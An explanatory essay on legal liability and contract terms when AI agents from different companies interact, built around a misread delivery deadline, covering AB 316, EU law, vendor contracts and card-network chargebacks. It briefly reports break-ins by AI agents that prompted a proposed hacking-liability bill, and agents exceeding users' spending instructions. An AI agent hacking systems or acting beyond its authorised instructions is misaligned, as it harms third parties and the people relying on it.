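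Under California's AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Anita Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, objects that when three companies' agents interact, the law doesn't specify which company loses this defence. The natural reading is that all three do, because the wording covers every defendant that developed, modified or used the AI. The harder problem is that AB 316 still lets a defendant dispute causation and present evidence that somebody else was at fault. The seller couldn't blame its agent's autonomy, but it could blame the undefined form and the vendor's instructions, and the other two companies could make similar arguments.

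### Agents that choose each other

Srinivasan argues more broadly that the law assumes somebody chose the combination of parts. A car maker, for example, decides which brakes to fit before it sells the car. But when one company's agent hands a task to a second company's agent, which calls on a third, no person has chosen that combination, and it forms while the task is running. A court applying the component parts doctrine would have to decide whether the first agent's developer had assembled a product whose parts it never specified. The rule that makes an employer liable for an employee's acts is similarly hard to apply, because it requires that someone authorised the work, and the chain of authority breaks when agents delegate across companies.

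This strains the idea of participating in a design, but courts have a way to adapt. The vendor did not choose this seller, but it decided to let its agent buy from any seller on the marketplace without checking what the seller meant by a deadline. A court could treat that decision as part of the agent's design. The argument is weaker when applied to the seller, whose agent only accepted an order.

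Srinivasan thinks the law on joint wrongdoers could in principle handle harm from several agents. Her concern is evidence. Without a record of the instructions and data that passed at each handoff, an injured person can't show which agent caused the harm, and a court has no basis for dividing the responsibility. She points to automated trading, decentralised finance and connected devices as fields where people tried to reconstruct such failures afterwards and could not do it reliably. She argues that much of the technology for better records exists, including OpenTelemetry's conventions for tracing what agents do, and that the legal mandate to use it is missing. Lawmakers should therefore require three things:

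- a log at every handoff of which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it
- an identity standard that connects each agent to its developer
- rules for dividing liability between developers whose agents combined without a human decision

The case for the mandate is good where a claimant doesn't know whom to sue. On the open internet, the resident might learn only that some agent had accepted an order, and an identity standard could give her a name. Reid and colleagues found that nobody is ready to issue such identities widely, which suggests that a mandate would also have to create an issuer.

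The proposed log would be less useful for tracing the fault itself. Like the companies' own logs, it would leave out how each agent read the date unless the mandate required that too. It might also lead to the wrong company. Srinivasan wants to trace each agent to its developer, but the meaning of "deadline" often comes from the company that deploys the agent and writes its instructions.

One option Srinivasan suggests for dividing liability is to presume that the developer of the orchestrating agent (the one that assigns tasks) is mainly responsible unless the developer proves otherwise. If the care home's agent counts as the orchestrator because it chose the seller's agent, the home's vendor is presumed mainly responsible. As with Wang and colleagues' attribution method, that result doesn't depend on who could most easily have prevented the wound.

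### Who bears the share of an insolvent company

Suppose a court assigns 50% of the responsibility for the resident's €300,000 loss to the seller, 30% to the marketplace operator and 20% to the vendor, but the seller is insolvent. How much the resident receives depends on whether each company owes only its own share or whether liability is joint and several, which lets her recover the whole sum from any one of them.

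| | Share | Each owes only its share | Joint and several; vendor pays first and absorbs the seller's share | Joint and several; solvent companies divide the seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | 50% | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Marketplace operator | 30% | €90,000 | €90,000 | €180,000 |
| Vendor | 20% | €60,000 | €210,000 | €120,000 |
| Resident receives | | €150,000 | €300,000 | €300,000 |

If each company owes only its share, the resident loses €150,000 because the seller, the company most responsible, has no money. With joint and several liability, she can collect the full €300,000 from the vendor, which can then claim €90,000 from the marketplace operator. Who bears the seller's €150,000 depends on national law. If the vendor does, it pays €210,000 in total, three and a half times its own share. If the two solvent companies divide it in proportion to their responsibility, the operator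 pays €180,000 in total and the vendor €120,000.

Supporters of joint and several liability usually argue that someone has to bear the loss when a wrongdoer is insolvent, and that a company that contributed to the harm has a weaker claim to protection than the person who suffered it. Critics usually object that claimants go after the richest company even if its share of responsibility is small. The EU directive favors the claimant. Many American states have restricted the rule. California keeps it for economic losses such as medical bills but limits each defendant to its own share of compensation for pain and suffering.

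Gabison and Xian expect courts to turn to joint and several liability when the causes of a failure between agents cannot be disentangled. Each company is then liable for the full amount, and courts avoid estimating each provider's contribution, which they dislike because it involves complicated litigation and a battle of experts. This prediction is based on general legal practice, but it is plausible because In and colleagues' specialists often disagreed about which step was faulty. Experts paid by opposing sides would presumably agree even less often, so a split of 50, 30 and 20% would be partly guesswork.

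Two US Senate proposals, neither of which Congress has passed, address the same problem. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), a discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March would make developers and deployers jointly and severally liable where both contributed to the harm. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would put most of the liability on developers. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified or intentionally misused a system. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that other deployers could ask a court to dismiss the claim against them, provided the developer is available, solvent and within the court's jurisdiction. The care home could therefore seek dismissal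 while its vendor was solvent, but might have to stay in the case if the vendor went bankrupt.

### Making the integrator liable

Putting liability on the integrator would avoid much of this difficulty. An injured person would have one company to sue and wouldn't need to know which agent misread the date. The integrator would have good reason to choose agents carefully, test them together and ask their suppliers what each field means. It could also recover money from those suppliers more easily than the resident could.

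The main objection is that the integrator may be unable to change either agent. Gabison and Xian make the related point that when one agent directs others, holding only the orchestrator liable gives nobody an incentive to improve the subagents. If a supplier's agent misreads one order in 20, the integrator can pay for the harm every time while the supplier leaves its agent unchanged.

If two agents consistently read a date differently, an integrator that can't change either agent can usually still add a connector that converts the date, and liability gives it a reason to do so. A connector doesn't help if an agent's reading varies from order to order. The integrator could then replace that agent, if another supplier exists, or get the supplier to agree to share the losses. Integrator liability therefore suits stable faults in systems that somebody deliberately assembled, with suppliers the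 integrator can replace or bargain with.

The care home's order has no integrator. A law that made integrators liable would either leave the resident with no one to sue or push the court to treat someone as the integrator. The vendor and the marketplace operator are both candidates, because the vendor's agent chose the seller and the operator brought the two agents together. If the purpose is to prevent another wound, the operator is the more useful choice because it can at least change the form.

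### Orders to repair

The Product Liability Directive makes companies pay compensation but, according to its preamble, does not oblige them to provide software updates. It does make neglecting updates more expensive, because it limits a manufacturer's defence. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product reached the market, but not if the cause was the lack of a safety update that it could have supplied. A seller that heard about the confusion over "deadline" and left its agent unchanged would struggle to use this defence after the next injury.

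The AI Act can require an actual repair. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Under Article 82, if a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers people's health or safety, a national authority must require the company to remove the risk. This is close to a repair duty for a fault in which every agent meets its specification, and it doesn't depend on blame. However, it applies only to high-risk systems, and the order concerns the system that presents the risk. An authority could make the seller change a high-risk agent that presents a risk, but it probably couldn't use Article 82 to make a marketplace rewrite an ordinary order form.

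A company may also fear that making a repair will help the other side in court. American federal courts generally don't let a claimant use a later repair to prove negligence or a product defect, so an operator could define "deadline" the day after the accident without creating evidence against itself. California's state courts don't apply this rule to strict product liability claims. Under the EU directive, a court deciding whether a product was defective may consider a recall or similar safety measure, but the measure alone doesn't create a presumption of defect.

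The most prominent new proposal in the United States, the AI Agent Accountability Act, addresses hacking by AI agents. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced it on 1 October 2026, after the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a company that knowingly runs an agent would be liable if the agent recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and the states' attorneys general could also sue to block operators and developers from committing such offences, which could force a company to change an agent or stop running it. The bill would not help the resident, whose case involved no hacking.

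The bill's prospects are unclear. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed it as a proposal on 18 November. If it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that many voters cared about AI, but that it is not yet clear what form Congress's work on it will take.

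American courts have begun to rule on AI systems, but none of the cases that Dickinson Wright discusses concerns a fault between two companies' AI agents. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to what its chatbot had told a customer. A federal court in California let a job applicant sue Workday, whose software screens candidates for employers, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In a pending suit, Florida's attorney general has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. Such an order would require a change in conduct, not just compensation, but it would apply only to one company's systems.

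The nearest precedent may be *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. After an oversight by a cryptocurrency exchange disrupted its software, automated trades went through at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades the next day, but the court ruled that it had no right to do so. Because the programs had no knowledge of their own, the court judged whether there had been a mistake by asking what the programmer knew. The programs followed fixed rules, so what the programmer had in mind was a fair guide to what they would do. It would be a poorer guide to the behaviour of an agent whose language model interpreted "deadline" without a definition from the programmer.

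## How contracts divide losses and repairs

Product liability law rarely compensates a company for lost sales, so the buyer of the late chairs has to rely on its contracts. Suppose the buyer and the seller each rent their agent from a different vendor. Each has a contract with its own vendor, and the two share a contract of sale. The vendors have no contract with each other.

### What vendors usually promise

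According to *Agentic AI* (2026), by the law firm Clifford Chance, a company that buys an agent usually bears the risk of what the agent does. *Spotlight on Agentic AI*, by the law firm Bristows, gives a similar account and explains that many suppliers just add a few terms about agents to their standard software contracts. The last column applies these typical contract terms to the chairs.

| Subject | Typical term | Effect on the late delivery |
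|---|---|---|
| The agent's actions | The vendor disclaims responsibility, and the customer has to review what the agent does | The vendor can reply that the buyer should have checked the order |
| Other companies' systems | The customer ensures that the data and systems the agent relies on are accurate | The vendor can blame the marketplace's form |
| Claims by third parties | Any indemnity (a promise to cover such claims) is narrow and mostly concerns intellectual property | The seller can't pass the buyer's claim on to its vendor |
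| Excluded losses | Lost profits, lost data and indirect losses | The vendor owes nothing for most of the lost sales |
| Cap | The fees the customer pays, often for one year | The vendor's maximum payment depends on its price, not on the harm |
| Logs | Often no right to see them | The buyer may not learn how its own agent read the date |
| Investigation and repair | Often no right to the vendor's help | The vendor can leave the agent as it is |

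Both firms advise companies on such contracts and are writing for customers here, so they have some reason to stress the dangers of signing standard terms. They write from professional experience and don't count contracts or compare named vendors. A large customer may negotiate terms that differ from the ones a vendor publishes. Clifford Chance thinks customers that pay substantial fees can probably get better terms, but that buyers of off-the-shelf tools may not be able to.

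Clifford Chance sees a contradiction in these contracts, because the supplier largely controls how an agent behaves, within the permissions the customer sets, but the customer bears the consequences if that behaviour breaks the law. This criticism fits the late delivery if the vendor's standard instructions defined "deadline" as the day of arrival, but less well if the buyer wrote that instruction. Vendors also have a reasonable case for capping their liability, because they can't easily predict how much a customer will lose through one bad order. Clifford Chance accepts that customers often have to choose between a cheaper product and a fairer split of liability.

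A customer also has to show that the vendor broke its contract before the cap matters. Bristows explains that English law requires suppliers to use reasonable care and skill, and that contracts often replace this with a duty to follow good industry practice. Both standards concern how the vendor developed and maintained the agent, so a vendor can meet them even if the agent makes a costly mistake. The customer must then prove that the breach caused the mistake, which is difficult when an agent may behave differently the next time. The buyer's agent did what its specification required, so the buyer would struggle even to identify a breach.

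A duty to review the agent's actions makes sense when the agent regularly reports back to a person, but less sense when the vendor sells the agent as able to work alone. Bristows considers it unclear how courts would treat these terms in that case, because judges are reluctant to read a contract in a way that leaves a party's main obligation without substance.

### Who bears the other €440,000

Suppose the order was much larger and the four lost days cost the buyer €500,000. Each company pays its vendor €60,000 a year, and each vendor caps its liability at one year's fees. The contract of sale has no cap.

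The result depends first on what "deadline" means in the contract of sale. If a court decides that it means dispatch, the seller kept its promise and the buyer bears the loss. If it means arrival, the seller owes the buyer €500,000. Whichever company loses can then try to recover money from its own vendor.

| Court's reading of "deadline" | Payment by the losing company's vendor | Buyer bears | Seller bears |
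|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch | €60,000 | €440,000 | €0 |
| Dispatch | €0 | €500,000 | €0 |
| Arrival | €60,000 | €0 | €440,000 |
| Arrival | €0 | €0 | €500,000 |

The outcomes in the rows where a vendor pays nothing are more likely, given the usual exclusions and the difficulty of proving a breach. Neither company can use its contract against the other's vendor. The buyer could sue the seller's vendor for negligence, but courts in England and many American states are generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses to someone who had no contract with the defendant.

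None of these outcomes obliges anyone to repair the interface. The vendor may have less reason to act after it has paid. If the €60,000 cap covers all claims in a year, a vendor that has reached it owes nothing for the next late order that year. The company that lost €440,000 has a strong reason to prevent a repeat, but it may have no right to see the agent's logs or make the vendor change anything.

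### Fix first, settle later

Companies that outsource their computing to several suppliers had this problem before they used AI agents. If one supplier runs the network, another the servers and a third the applications, each can respond to a failure by waiting for proof that another supplier caused it. A "fix first, settle later" clause requires the suppliers to restore the service immediately and argue about the cost afterwards.

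A cloud services contract on Contracts Finder, the UK government's register of public contracts, includes a standard collaboration agreement for suppliers that each have their own contract with the same public body, called the Buyer. The agreement adds duties that all the suppliers share.

The suppliers first have two weeks to propose what they need from each other. The Buyer then has ten working days to write a detailed plan, which must cover the interfaces that involve all the suppliers. A supplier can reject the plan only if it imposes heavier obligations than the suppliers' own proposals did. This makes the Buyer responsible for describing the interfaces before anything fails, and limits each supplier's power to obstruct the plan.

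If a dispute arises, the parties' representatives have five working days to resolve it. The parties then normally have ten working days to agree on a mediator, who can't impose a decision, and 20 more to negotiate. After these seven weeks, any of them can go to court. Meanwhile, clause 9.4 requires all parties to keep meeting their obligations under the agreement and their own contracts.

That clause is close to "fix first, settle later", but it only requires companies to continue existing work, not to take on new repairs. It helps if a supplier would otherwise withdraw its engineers until somebody paid. It could make matters worse in the case of the chairs, because the seller believes it must dispatch goods on the date in the order, so it would keep sending chairs that arrive late.

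Clause 4.2 is more useful for a repair because it requires suppliers to give any additional cooperation the Buyer reasonably needs for the continuous delivery of its services. The Buyer could use it to ask two suppliers to agree on the meaning of a field, though a supplier might object that the service was running normally.

A supplier that breaks the collaboration agreement also defaults on its own contract with the Buyer, and the Buyer can remove it from the agreement. The risk of default and removal probably matters more than damages, which the agreement caps at a figure the Buyer sets. The agreement excludes claims for lost profits but lets the Buyer recover extra operating costs and wasted spending.

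The agreement doesn't name a company to lead repairs or set a deadline for finishing them. The published copy leaves the suppliers' names blank, so it shows what the government offers its buyers but not how well the terms work. The agreement also depends on all the suppliers having the same customer. The buyer and the seller of the chairs have no common customer, but both have accepted the marketplace's rules, so the marketplace's operator could take the role that the agreement gives the Buyer.

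### A clause for the late chairs

The marketplace could add the following terms to its rules. They borrow from the UK agreement but are stricter about repair.

| Term in plain words | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| "Deadline" means the day the goods reach the buyer's address. | Both agents need the same definition. |
| After a complaint, both traders keep their records of the order and a copy of their agent's instructions. | A repair may otherwise destroy the evidence of what went wrong. |
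| The operator leads the repair. Within seven days of a complaint, it decides what must change and who must change it. | Traders can't each wait for the other. |
| That company makes the change within 14 days, even if it disputes the cause. Making the change admits nothing. | The argument about fault no longer delays the work. |
| Until the change passes a test, a person at each company confirms delivery dates. The operator may suspend a trader that refuses. | The fault does no further harm in the meantime. |
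| If a trader disputes the operator's decision, an independent expert rules on it within ten days. The ruling binds everyone on the repair but not on compensation. | The operator's own form may be the problem. |
| The operator pays for the work at first. All three companies then share the cost equally, unless a later ruling on fault divides it differently. | The company that does the work doesn't have to chase the others for money. |

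The first term defines one field, while the others cover fields that nobody has thought to define. Suppose the marketplace had adopted only the other terms. The buyer complains on 18 May, and by 25 May the operator decides to replace the field with separate dates for dispatch and arrival. It tells the seller to have its agent plan deliveries around the arrival date. The seller still thinks the buyer was careless, but it has to make the change by 8 June. The €500,000 claim can take another year to resolve without delaying other traders.

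The sixth term provides for expert determination, in which the parties agree beforehand to let a specialist decide a technical question. It is usually quicker than a court case and, unlike mediation, ends in a decision. It suits a question such as whether the seller's agent now reads the new field correctly. It is less suited to deciding who should pay €500,000, because that may depend on witnesses and contract law. An expert who must rule in ten days will make mistakes, so the ruling should be easy to reverse if a repair causes new trouble.

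If the seller's vendor controls the relevant part of the agent, the seller has promised a repair within 14 days that it can't make itself or force the vendor to make. The UK agreement deals with a similar problem by requiring suppliers to ensure that their subcontractors cooperate. The seller would need a matching promise from its vendor, with a shorter deadline. If the vendor's only penalty for missing that deadline is damages under the same €60,000 cap, it may decide that paying them costs less than making the repair. A right to cancel the contract would put more pressure on the vendor.

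Bristows suggests that customers ask vendors to commit to measurable results. For instance, a buyer could ask its vendor to guarantee that 98% of orders arrive by the date the buyer needs them. The late chairs would count against that figure whichever agent had misunderstood the date, so the vendor would have a reason to investigate recurring mismatches. But vendors would probably resist or charge more, because sellers' agents and lorry drivers also affect the result.

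If one of the agents is a high-risk system, the AI Act requires a written agreement with its suppliers, and that agreement could also include repair terms.

### Card networks and agents

Like a marketplace, a card network can bind companies that have no contract with each other. When a shopper pays by card, the shopper's bank (the issuer) and the merchant's bank (the acquirer) have usually both accepted the network's rules. Visa says its rules govern the banks and other financial institutions in its system, and it refers merchants to their agreement with their acquirer for additional requirements. The issuer similarly has an agreement with the shopper. If the shopper successfully disputes a payment, the issuer takes the money back from the acquirer, which takes it from the merchant. This reversal, called a chargeback, works even though the issuer and the merchant have never dealt with each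 other directly.

Card networks have started to adapt these arrangements to agents. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework to 18 April. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that a company that lets users pay through agents must register with Visa, verify each user's instructions, enforce the limits users set, and keep records. Complying doesn't protect the company from a customer who claims that the agent exceeded its authority. Large merchants can shift some of their risk to that company by contract, but small ones often lack the bargaining power.

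According to TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, the rules make the cardholder responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". TinyFish quotes only that phrase, and the surrounding text may qualify it. TinyFish also says that neither Visa's nor Mastercard's public guides include a dispute category specifically for agents.

FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an article that the law firm prepared with the help of generative AI, reports that Mastercard's public processing rules don't mention agents, although the company has separate programmes for them. A bank therefore has to infer how to treat an agent's payment from older rules, which distinguish payments that a cardholder starts from payments that a merchant starts later with the cardholder's permission. If an agent finds a new merchant by itself and pays a week later,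 the payment fits neither category well.

In the Los Angeles Times' *Visa lets ChatGPT spend your money, promising new guardrails for AI shopping* (2026), Visa's Jack Forestell said that the company will still settle disputes by asking whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He said this might change if both did everything right but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem". The late delivery fits that description well. Visa's response is to change the data it collects and the digital tokens that stand in for card numbers, which is an attempt to repair its own part of the interface.

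Suppose an American consumer's agent buys a single chair, with the same confusion over the date. If the consumer paid by credit card, federal law allows a dispute over goods not delivered as agreed. The consumer could use this rule if "deadline" meant arrival, and according to Mondaq, the merchant would probably bear such losses in practice. With a debit card, a consumer who has given an agent the payment details is presumed to have authorised its purchases, even unintended ones, and so has fewer grounds for a dispute.

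PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that an enforcement attorney from New York wants AI providers to bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions. That rule would make providers more careful about spending limits, but it wouldn't cover the chair, because the agent followed its instructions.

American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce*. Its competitors have not gone that far. If the late chair counted as an erroneous purchase, the consumer might get a refund without anyone proving which agent was wrong. American Express would then have a reason to look for recurring faults, unless small refunds cost it less.

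Chargebacks can put pressure on a merchant to repair a fault even when each loss is small. According to Mondaq, merchants with many chargebacks risk penalties or losing the services they need to take cards. A seller that ignored one complaint about a late chair would take 50 chargebacks more seriously. But the seller faces this pressure even if the marketplace's form is causing the confusion.

There is little experience of such disputes so far. Visa (2026) announced on 2 July that agents had made live purchases from independent European merchants, and TinyFish counts only four merchants. The Paypers also reports that Chargebacks911 warned that the industry has introduced agents without adequate ways to resolve disputes. Chargebacks911 sells dispute-handling software, so it benefits from that concern, but Forestell's remark about problems in the middle suggests that Visa also sees a gap.

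### Companies outside every agreement

A bilateral contract binds only the two companies that signed it. Covering every pair among 300 traders would take 44,850 contracts. Under a membership scheme, each trader accepts one set of rules, so 300 acceptances are enough. This is how a marketplace or a card network can bind companies that have never heard of each other. But each company still has to join, and a seller that an agent finds on the open internet may not belong to any scheme the buyer has joined.

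The order itself can be a contract, even between strangers. The buyer's agent could include the sentence "the goods must arrive by 14 May" in every order, and a seller's agent that accepted the order would accept that meaning. This takes little effort and is worth doing. However, it settles the meaning for only one sale and doesn't oblige the seller to repair its agent before the next buyer orders. The buyer also can't enforce the term against a company it can't identify.

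Payment by card would bring the seller under at least some common rules, but agents can also pay in other ways. FBT Gibbons gives the example of x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets an agent pay in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. The payment settles instantly, and the protocol provides no chargeback. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze or reverse payments, but they usually do so at the request of a court or the police, so this wouldn't help a buyer whose chairs arrive late. The buyer can tell its agent to use only sellers that take cards or belong to the marketplace, which keeps some protection but rules out other sellers that might be cheaper.
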